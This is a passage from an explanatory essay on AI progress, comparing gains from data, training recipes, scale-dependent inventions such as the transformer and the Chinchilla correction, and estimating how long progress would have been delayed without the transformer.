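The same post checks this against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its model matches GPT-2 but costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The post's guess is that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the chips more efficiently and 8-fold from data. If so, algorithms and data together improved 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. An experiment later in 2026 gave a similar rate.

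### Separating data from models

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran the kind of experiment Whitfill had asked for and published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset, both from that year. They then trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets.

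The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and covered changes to the network and the training procedure. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, drew on a scrape of the whole web. Its makers filtered the pages with a program they had trained to recognise text likely to improve a model's performance.

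Patel and Han looked for the best split between model size and amount of data for each combination of training recipe and dataset, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. All the models had the same tokenizer and context length. Their losses weren't comparable because they had trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score.

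At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51 times a year, and six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24 times a year. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57 times a year.

They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They had trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, and a model that added a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if the two gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP multiplied, the total would be about 44-fold, three times what they measured. The gains from the newest recipe and the newest dataset therefore seem to overlap considerably, even though each works without the other.

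The experiment has several limits, most of which Patel and Han point out themselves:

- Their largest budget was about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's and 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering probably helps them more than it helps large ones.
- Many changes to models since 2019 keep large training runs stable or make long texts manageable. These changes have little effect at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so 3.7 is probably too low for the frontier.
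- The results depend on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than the older OpenWebText on these questions. It might have done better on questions about programming.
- They could tune each recipe only a little, and another choice of recipe or dataset for a given year might have changed the results.
- They did not test synthetic data, which AI models write, or data that companies pay experts to produce.

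The first two limits make data look more important relative to models, so the ratio of about three to one may not hold for large training runs. The experiment is evidence that data matters a lot, but weaker evidence that it matters three times as much as everything else. It is also unclear how long data can keep improving, because most of the datasets are selections from the same scrape of the web, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Synthetic data may solve this problem, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

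### What the estimates mean for the compute view

The table shows what several estimates would mean if compute grew by a factor of 4.1 each year. The share is on a logarithmic scale, and the delay comes from the formula used earlier.

| Software progress per year | Source of the figure | Software's share of growth in effective compute | Delay from losing a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest value in the review | 6% | 18 months |
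| 1.57 times | Patel and Han | 24% | 15 months |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 44% | 11 months |
| 10 times | Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 | 62% | 7 months |
| 300 times | Highest value in the review | 80% | 4 months |

All but the lowest of these figures are too high for compute alone to explain progress. Even at Patel and Han's rate, someone using the methods and data of 2019 would need about 15 times as much compute to match a small model from 2025.

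But as the last column shows, faster software progress also means that each missing idea sets AI back less. Someone who holds the compute view can therefore accept that compute alone doesn't explain AI progress and still argue that particular inventors hardly matter, because so many people are improving methods and data.

There is some evidence that many people contribute to better training methods. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorted the contest's records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Some contestants invented new methods, such as the Muon optimiser, which changes how training adjusts a model's parameters. Others adapted published ideas or only changed a setting. One record came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software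 library. This made training 9% faster, and someone else would soon have thought of it.

Improvements in data seem to depend even less on particular inventors. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that developers could have found many past improvements by training models on different data and keeping what worked best. A laboratory with enough compute can run such tests without a rare insight. If better data produced most of the gain, that supports the argument that inventors are interchangeable.

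The AlexNet records are more mixed. Every record after AlexNet came from two companies, Google (GoogLeNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet) and China's Megvii (both versions of ShuffleNet), but many of the ideas in these networks came from other groups. For example, researchers at Microsoft popularized the residual connection, a shortcut that lets information skip layers, in 2015.

The language-model study is weak evidence that progress is steady, because Ho and colleagues built a constant rate into their formula. When they let the rate change once, it differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, but only slightly when they placed the change in other years. They didn't have enough data to be confident in either result. They estimated that the transformer alone improved performance as much as using 9.6 times the compute would, which was about 23% of the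 total gain from methods on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress was even more concentrated in a few changes.

Even a perfectly smooth trend would not prove that inventors are interchangeable. Hundreds of small improvements can add up to a steady rate whether or not someone else would have made each one, because losing any one of them would barely change the rate. The small improvements are probably easy to replace. How easily a large one, such as the transformer, could be replaced depends on who else was close to finding it and what the alternatives could do with more compute.

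## Whether better methods depend on scale

The main alternative to the transformer was the LSTM, which researchers can still train to see how it responds to more compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this while trying to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They attribute most of it to a few scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. On their account, developers made much of their software progress by using one or two old ideas in ever larger training runs.

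Gundlach and colleagues revised several figures after first publishing the paper in November 2025. For example, the total gain they could account for fell from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Other writers often quote the older figures, and the abstract the team posted for the 2026 ICML conference still says 6,930-fold.

### Changes with a fixed gain

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern feature at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

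| Modern feature | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network instead of after | Keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU | Transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17 times |
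| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrink the training steps over time | Under 1.05 times |

Each gain is less than twofold, and the gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four features together to build an older-style transformer, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as that version, although multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55. The gains also overlapped in the full comparison with the LSTM described earlier.

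These improvements also hardly depend on scale. According to the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute raises the modern transformer's advantage over the older-style one by only about 11%.

### Transformers against LSTMs

To compare the two designs across scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. They fitted a scaling law to each design, with the same floor of 1.9:

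- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

The transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss.

The two exponents determine how fast this advantage grows. If a transformer uses compute C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to reach the same loss. Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is proportional to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

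### The Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided their compute between a bigger model and more text. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times their previous size. They tested this with Chinchilla, which beat a DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

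Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this correction saves, without training any models. They assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss was correct, used it to find the loss a developer would get by following the 2020 rule, and then calculated how much compute the better split would need to reach that loss. By that formula, the two rules do equally well at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 2020 rule uses 3.7 times as much compute as the better split needs at 1.3×10²² FLOP, and about 11 times as much at 3×10²³, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3.

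Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this costly mistake lasted two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. If he is right, researchers corrected the mistake soon after doing so became valuable, and more compute helped them find it.

### Reconstructing progress to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical scale of training in 2023, and added estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested.

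| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using the 2020 rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes with a fixed gain | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, however, all the tested changes together give a gain of 7.9 times. Including estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, raises this to about 76 times.

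Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap between their figure of 3,360 and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 at 6.5-fold. This is too small, because their figure covers eleven years and Ho and colleagues' covers nine. Their annual rate is 2.1-fold and Ho and colleagues' is about 2.8-fold, which leaves a gap of more than 20-fold over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the gap.

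Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate what would have happened if training runs had stopped growing. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to transformers.

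### Progress compared with what?

Scale-dependence also means that the rate of software progress depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and change only the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2 times, because they assume the two scaling curves have the same slope, so measured against that baseline there is no progress.

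Both measurements are correct. The gap between the LSTM and the newer model widens even though nobody has invented anything since the first year. A forecaster would be wrong to conclude from the 63% that researchers will keep discovering new methods at that pace.

This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from compute and how much from ideas. The extra gain requires both a large computer and the transformer, which was invented in 2017. Whether someone credits the gain to compute or to the transformer depends on which one they imagine removing.

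### Weaknesses in the evidence

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the reconstruction extends the curves by about five powers of ten. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho mostly accepts the argument but describes this step as "heroically extrapolating". Over that distance, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the total gain would be 485-fold if the true difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Either way, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction would still account for most of the gain.

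The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for an older optimiser that people had long thought was much worse for transformers. But the experiments could also have missed some of the transformer's advantage on long texts, because every model read only 128 tokens (about a paragraph) at a time.

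Earlier research on other tasks had mixed results. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs at modelling speech. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of training data for machine translation and found little difference between several designs, including one that combined transformers and LSTMs.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a fixed 2 times, but Forethought cites two papers in which it grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. If either paper is right, even more of the progress depended on scale, but that portion came from more than two inventions.

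Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a 2024 comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues, in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3. They say newer datasets, such as the most recent one Patel and Han tested, could make a bigger difference. The gains from better data may even shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, claims that removing poor text helps small training runs, but that keeping everything is best with enough compute.

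The experiments also leave out post-training. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because it strengthens successful attempts and small models often produce none. Nobody has published a curve for this effect like the one for loss. Ho adds that models improved a lot in the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than dependence on scale does.

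### Progress at one small scale

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what people can achieve without bigger training runs. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this took 45 minutes with Karpathy's code in early 2024. The record was 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. Wang (2026) reported in June that the AI company Recursive had cut it to 77 seconds.

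That is a 35-fold improvement in little more than two years, far above the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small models. But the contest measures time, so running the chips more efficiently counts even if the model needs just as many operations. Contestants also tune everything for one model and one machine, and the starting code left plenty of room for improvement. The record improved 15-fold in the first year and 2.3-fold in the next 17 months.

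The contest is also unlikely to reveal scale-dependent innovations, because a method that slows down a tiny model but greatly improves a large one would never set a record.

Byrnes thinks this kind of tuning always runs into a limit, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its maximum speed. One reader of his post pointed out that large training runs reached about 30% of their chips' maximum speed in 2019, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached only about 40% in 2024. Engineers had worked hard in between, but much of their effort went into keeping ever larger groups of chips busy.

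Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold improvement since 2018. His estimate includes a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the features that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2 for tricks they left out. The same reader listed more than a dozen such tricks from recent Chinese models and thought that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gave about a twofold improvement by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that these tricks were important but came after the period the paper studied, which ended in mid-2023.

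Byrnes wanted these numbers for an older argument about machine learning. Some people, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, believe that researchers quickly get close to the best results their hardware and data allow. In 2018, Christiano guessed that if 20 good graduate students from 1990 had a large budget and the computers, software tools and data of 2017, they could nearly match the best systems of 2017 in three years. Others believe that many improvements always remain, and that these take thousands of person-years to find and together make an enormous difference.

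Byrnes thinks the history of language models fits Christiano's view better, though he calls the evidence weak and makes an exception for new paradigms. If he is right, individual researchers matter little within a paradigm, because whoever is working in it will soon find most of what there is to find. The exception is large, since the transformer might count as a new paradigm.

### Experiments need compute too

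More compute can also help researchers find better methods, because they need it to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look weak at small scale but turn out to be useful at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. It seemed to offer little in 2019, when researchers tested it on small models that had memory to spare, but it later became important for large ones.

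Even small experiments use a lot of computing power when there are many of them. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimiser and a few settings. Their roughly 10,000 training runs took 14,000 hours of chip time and reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. No company could afford 10,000 experiments at the size of its largest model.

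Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments now match the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replies that the experiments researchers call small have grown. An experiment on hundreds of modern chips is small for a leading laboratory, but few people outside such a laboratory could run it.

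How far good researchers can make up for a shortage of compute is partly an economic question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can replace compute fairly easily. If it is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, so hiring more researchers without buying more compute achieves nothing.

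Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured research compute in FLOP, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models.

The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while an experiment near the frontier became much more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the relevant price is that of compute, which fell, the growing share suggests that compute is replacing researchers. If it is the price of a frontier experiment, which rose, the growing share suggests that researchers can't do without compute.

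Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which measure is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run essentially constant, and they warn that it could badly distort the estimate near zero. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

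If better methods depend on scale, the supply of compute limits how fast anyone can find them, as the compute view suggests. Otherwise, a group with unusually good ideas can make up for having fewer chips.

### Davidson's reply

The same issue comes up in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find methods that make them better at research, so progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Many models of this scenario depend on *r*, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs, estimates of *r* based on those gains are too high for a world where compute stays fixed.

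In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but thinks the error is small. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous one, perhaps every few months, rather than with an LSTM. Compute grows only a little between these comparisons, so it inflates the result only slightly.

An example in the style of Davidson's, with invented numbers, shows the effect:

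1. In January a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. In July it trains another with a new method and 2×10²⁵ FLOP. The January method would have needed 6×10²⁵ FLOP to do as well, so the company reports a gain of 3.
3. To remove the effect of scale, it also trains a smaller model with the new method and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The January method would have needed 2.5×10²⁵ to match that one, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

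Here, doubling the compute increased the gain by a fifth. If the gain had kept growing at that rate and the company had waited until its training runs were a thousand times larger, it would have measured a gain of about 15 instead of 2.5.

Even the small error could matter, because *r* depends on the growth rate, which depends on the logarithm of the gain. Lowering the gain from 3 to 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a sixth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Cutting *r* by a sixth would lower the 1.2 estimate to the threshold of 1 but leave the 1.9 estimate well above it.

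Davidson does not know how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to check. His reply applies only to measurements over short periods, so it does not affect Gundlach and colleagues' explanation of the gains since 2012, which uses the LSTM as its baseline.

### A few inventions and a lot of compute

Gundlach and colleagues' results support both the compute view and the contingency view. If developers had kept training runs small, the transformer would have been a moderate improvement over the LSTM, and the Chinchilla correction would have had no benefit. Most of the efficiency gain appeared only because developers bought more compute. But 88% of the gain came from these two changes, and without them the same compute would have achieved far less.

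Losing a scale-dependent innovation also delays progress more than the delay formula suggests, because the formula assumes a fixed gain. Suppose an improvement multiplies effective compute by 10 today, its gain grows by half every year, and effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year with it. Without the improvement, effective compute would start at a tenth of the level and grow 8.2-fold a year. A milestone due now would come 13 months late, one due in five years 25 months late, and one due in ten years 36 months late. With a fixed tenfold gain, each delay would be 11 months.

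But as an improvement becomes more valuable, it also becomes easier to notice. Forethought argues that on today's computers even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. The most important inventions could therefore be among the easiest to rediscover, as long as somebody tries them at a large enough scale.

That condition may not hold for every idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model first and drop it if it fails, so they could miss such a method for years, however much compute they had. To find it, someone with a large computer would have to be willing to spend money on an idea that had already failed on a small model.

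## Whether AI would have stalled without the transformer

The transformer is the hardest case for anyone who thinks inventors are interchangeable. Eight researchers at Google described it in one paper in June 2017. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

### What the transformer changed

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time. After each token it updates its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that serves as its memory of the text so far. The state after token 1,000 depends on the state after token 999, so the network has to process the text in order, even in training, when the whole text is available from the start. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, and extra processors don't help. Developers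 can process many texts side by side to keep a chip busy, but the chip's memory limits how many. Recurrent networks also forget, because information from the first token has to survive 999 updates to affect the state after token 1,000.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and connected tokens only through attention, which works like this:

1. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value.
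2. It scores how relevant each other token is by multiplying the query by that token's key, number by number, and adding up the results. It divides the score by √d, where d is the length of the lists, to stop scores from growing too large.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It takes the average of all the values, using these weights.

In "the river had burst its bank", a large weight on "river" would help the network treat "bank" as the side of a river. The network doesn't need the result for one token before it processes the next, so a graphics chip can process the whole text at once. This helps only in training, because a transformer still writes its answers one token at a time.

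The disadvantage of attention is that it compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. An attention layer takes roughly n²d operations for a text of n tokens, and a recurrent layer takes roughly nd², where d is the length of the list that represents each token. Attention therefore takes fewer operations when n is smaller than d. In the smaller model that Vaswani and colleagues trained, d was 512, and few sentences have that many tokens.

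"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation. From English to German, the smaller of its two models beat the best earlier single network with a sixth of the training compute, and the best ensemble, a group of networks that translate together, with less than a twentieth. From English to French, the larger model used about a fifth as much compute as the best single network and a fiftieth as much as the best ensemble. The gain was therefore between fivefold and fiftyfold, depending on the comparison, and perhaps more, since the transformers also translated better. For predicting text, Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage over an LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

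### Where the idea came from

Google's researchers did not invent attention, as Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, points out. Several groups had been working towards the transformer for three years:

- In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, so that it could look back at every word of the original sentence.
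- In January 2016 researchers at the University of Edinburgh used self-attention, in which a text attends to itself, inside an LSTM.
- In June 2016 a Google team that included Jakob Uszkoreit used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
- In October 2016 DeepMind published ByteNet, a translation network that replaced recurrence with convolution.
- In May 2017, five weeks before the transformer paper, Facebook published a translation network that combined convolution with attention and also trained in parallel.

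Uszkoreit wanted to replace recurrent networks altogether, but his collaborators on the 2016 paper preferred to apply what they had to Google's products. He suggested the idea over lunch to a colleague, Illia Polosukhin, who was looking for a faster way to answer search questions. Ashish Vaswani and then others joined them. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the experiments took five months.

Their early versions were only about as good as an LSTM. Then Noam Shazeer, an experienced Google engineer, overheard some of the team talking as he walked past, decided to join and wrote his own version of the code, which worked much better. According to a note in the paper, he proposed scaling by √d and running several attention calculations, called heads, side by side.

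This history supports both sides. Attention was common by 2017, and Google, DeepMind and Facebook were all trying to get rid of recurrence. But few people expected attention alone to be enough. Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical, and so was the Google colleague who had first told one of the eight about self-attention. Without Shazeer's chance involvement, the team might have reported a model that only matched the LSTM, and other researchers might have ignored it.

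### Branwen and Christiano

Branwen and Paul Christiano argued about this online in 2021. Christiano had said that the switch from LSTMs to transformers was not a good example of a sudden leap, because the gain was not that large. He said he would be surprised if one innovation made the difference between a method that stops improving with scale and one that keeps improving.

Branwen replied that the transformer had done that. He said that LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters were almost unknown because they gained so little from being larger. In his alternative history, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, gets little from it and gives up. Other companies don't start their own large models, and language modelling becomes a mature technology that stalls for decades until new ideas or far more compute arrive. He thought people could observe this, since nobody had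 produced a recurrent network that scaled well in the four years since the transformer appeared.

Christiano answered that nobody can observe what would have happened without the transformer "by simply looking", because it depends on what other researchers would have done and how well it would have worked. He also asked what exactly was missing from Branwen's alternative history, given that attention with LSTMs was already popular by 2017. In that history, everyone might have ignored attention after 2014, or they might have used it widely without anyone thinking of self-attention. He agreed that the transformer had had a large effect, but thought Branwen had guessed badly about what would have happened without it.

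Branwen had some evidence that LSTMs level off. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers, but stopped improving after about 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving with more context. But Branwen exaggerated how small recurrent networks were. In January 2017 Shazeer and others at Google described an LSTM-based model with up to 137 billion parameters, although it used only a small fraction of them for each word.

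Christiano was right on the main point. Most researchers had stopped looking for a better recurrent network, so the lack of one by 2021 is weak evidence about a world without transformers. His question also affects the answer, because a world that never discovered attention would have been much further behind than one that had attention but kept recurrence. The world with attention is much closer to the real situation in early 2017.

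### Could someone else have worked it out?

Branwen later proposed a tutorial that would derive the transformer from simpler models. Gwern Branwen, in *You Could've Invented Transformers*, starts with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words have followed the last few, and fixes one weakness at a time:

1. Counting fails for rare phrases, so represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words.
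2. Train a neural network to predict the next word from the last few lists.
3. To handle longer passages, slide the same small network along the text, which is convolution.
4. Distant words still affect each other only through many layers, so let every position influence every other through fixed weights.
5. Fixed weights can't adapt to the text, so compute them from the words themselves. This leads to attention.
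6. Attention ignores word order, so add information about each word's position.

Branwen calls the move to attention in step 5 the trickiest and admits it is not obvious. He also says that his sequence is an imaginary history for teaching, and that the real inventors relied on a huge amount of trial and error.

Branwen's steps are therefore weak evidence that someone else would soon have invented the transformer, since most inventions look like a series of small steps once people understand them. Two of his steps also use designs published after the transformer. The fixed weights in step 4 come from MLP-Mixer, a 2021 network, and the first adaptive weights in step 5 come from a 2019 paper on dynamic convolutions. In the 2021 discussion, Branwen had said that networks like MLP-Mixer probably wouldn't exist without the transformer, because people found them by asking how much of a transformer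 they could remove.

The tutorial shows that the transformer combines several separate ideas. Someone who found only some of them would still have had a better model than before, which makes a gradual rediscovery more likely.

### How long the delay would have been

Suppose that nobody found any substitute, and that developers kept using LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the loss at 2023 scale is 352-fold. If compute still grew 4.1 times a year and nothing else made up the difference, the delay formula gives:

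t = ln 352 / ln 4.1 = 4.2 years

Models as good as those of 2023 would have arrived in 2027. The 352-fold figure may be too low, because it compares a transformer trained under the mistaken 2020 rule for model size with an LSTM trained with the best split between model size and data. With the best split for both, the gap is about 1,300-fold and the delay would be 5.1 years.

A constant loss would delay every later milestone equally, but LSTMs also have a smaller scaling exponent than transformers, so the delay keeps getting longer. The scaling laws show by how much:

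1. A transformer's loss follows L − E = A / C^α. An LSTM's follows L − E = A′ / C′^α′, where α′ is smaller than α.
2. At the same loss, the two right-hand sides are equal. Taking logarithms gives ln C′ = (α/α′) × ln C + k, where k is a constant.
3. Compute grows by a factor g each year, so ln C rises by ln g each year. If transformers take T years to get from one level of loss to the next, ln C rises by T × ln g over that time.
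4. By step 2, ln C′ has to rise by (α/α′) × T × ln g. It also rises by only ln g each year, so LSTMs take (α/α′) × T years.

The ratio of the exponents therefore gives how many times longer LSTMs take to make the same progress. It is 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, for modern transformers, and 0.089/0.067, or 1.33, for the older kind. If compute grows at the same steady rate in both histories, progress that takes transformers one year takes LSTMs about 16 or 17 months, whatever that rate is.

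The table starts from a delay of 4.2 years in 2023 and shows how late each later level would be.

| Year in which transformers reach the level | Constant 352-fold loss | Exponent ratio of 1.33 | Exponent ratio of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.2 years | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 2026 | 4.2 years | 5.1 years | 5.3 years |
| 2028 | 4.2 years | 5.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 2033 | 4.2 years | 7.4 years | 8.0 years |

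The stretch depends on a small difference between two exponents. Assuming the transformer's exponent is right, the ratio would be about 1.27 if the true difference were 25% smaller and about 1.54 if it were 25% larger. Ho and colleagues found no sign in their historical data that better methods had changed the exponents much. If that is right, the delay would not grow. But their model looked for a gradual change over the years, so it could easily have missed a single jump in 2017.

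These calculations also leave out training time. They count arithmetic operations, but an LSTM takes longer than a transformer to do the same number of operations because it has to process each text in order.

Branwen's scenario is worse than any of these because funding stops. If disappointing results had slowed compute growth to twofold a year, making up a 352-fold loss would have taken 8.5 years instead of 4.2.

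All these figures also depend on the assumption that nobody would have found a substitute for the transformer or improved the LSTM for years. If an equally good design had appeared two years later and compute had kept growing, every delay would have been at most about two years, whatever the exponents. So the delay depends mostly on how soon a substitute would have appeared.

### Substitutes within reach in 2017

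Facebook's convolutional network already trained in parallel, which solved the main hardware problem. It scored 25.2 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The smaller version of the transformer scored 27.3 with a third of the compute. Convolution connects distant words only through several layers, but Facebook's network also used attention to refer to the original sentence. Adding self-attention would have been a fairly small step, and several groups had already used it for other tasks.

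Another approach was to keep recurrence but make it simpler. Suppose that each state depends on the previous one only through multiplication and addition:

h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂

If the numbers a and b depend only on the text, a chip can calculate all of them at once. It can then merge the first two steps into one of the same kind, h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂), without first calculating h₁. By merging neighbouring steps into pairs, then merging neighbouring pairs, and so on, it can process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. An ordinary LSTM can't do this, because what it stores and discards at each step depends on the previous state.

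Researchers were already trying this kind of simplification. In November 2016, a team at Salesforce published the quasi-recurrent network, which did most of its computation in parallel and ran up to 16 times as fast as an LSTM. Two more groups published fast recurrent networks in September 2017, one of them using the merging method above. These projects are some of the best evidence that researchers could have found a substitute for the transformer, because they began before it was famous. But nobody trained these networks at anything like GPT-3's scale, so they don't show that researchers had solved the problem.

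Stephen Merity, who had worked on the Salesforce network, asked in *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) whether progress would have stopped until somebody reinvented the transformer if its inventors had never published. He thought progress would have moved to other areas instead. To test this, he added a single attention head to an LSTM and trained it on one graphics chip in about a day.

The test was to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. Scores are in bits per character, a form of loss, so lower is better. The best LSTM without attention in his comparison scored 1.15, and his model scored 1.08. A slightly smaller transformer scored 1.06, and the best transformer, with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 0.99. Most of the benefit came from one attention head, and attention had been available since 2014. But his model still processed text in order, and he had borrowed another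 of its layers from the transformer. With 52 million parameters, it was also far too small to show whether the design would scale.

### Recurrent networks since 2017

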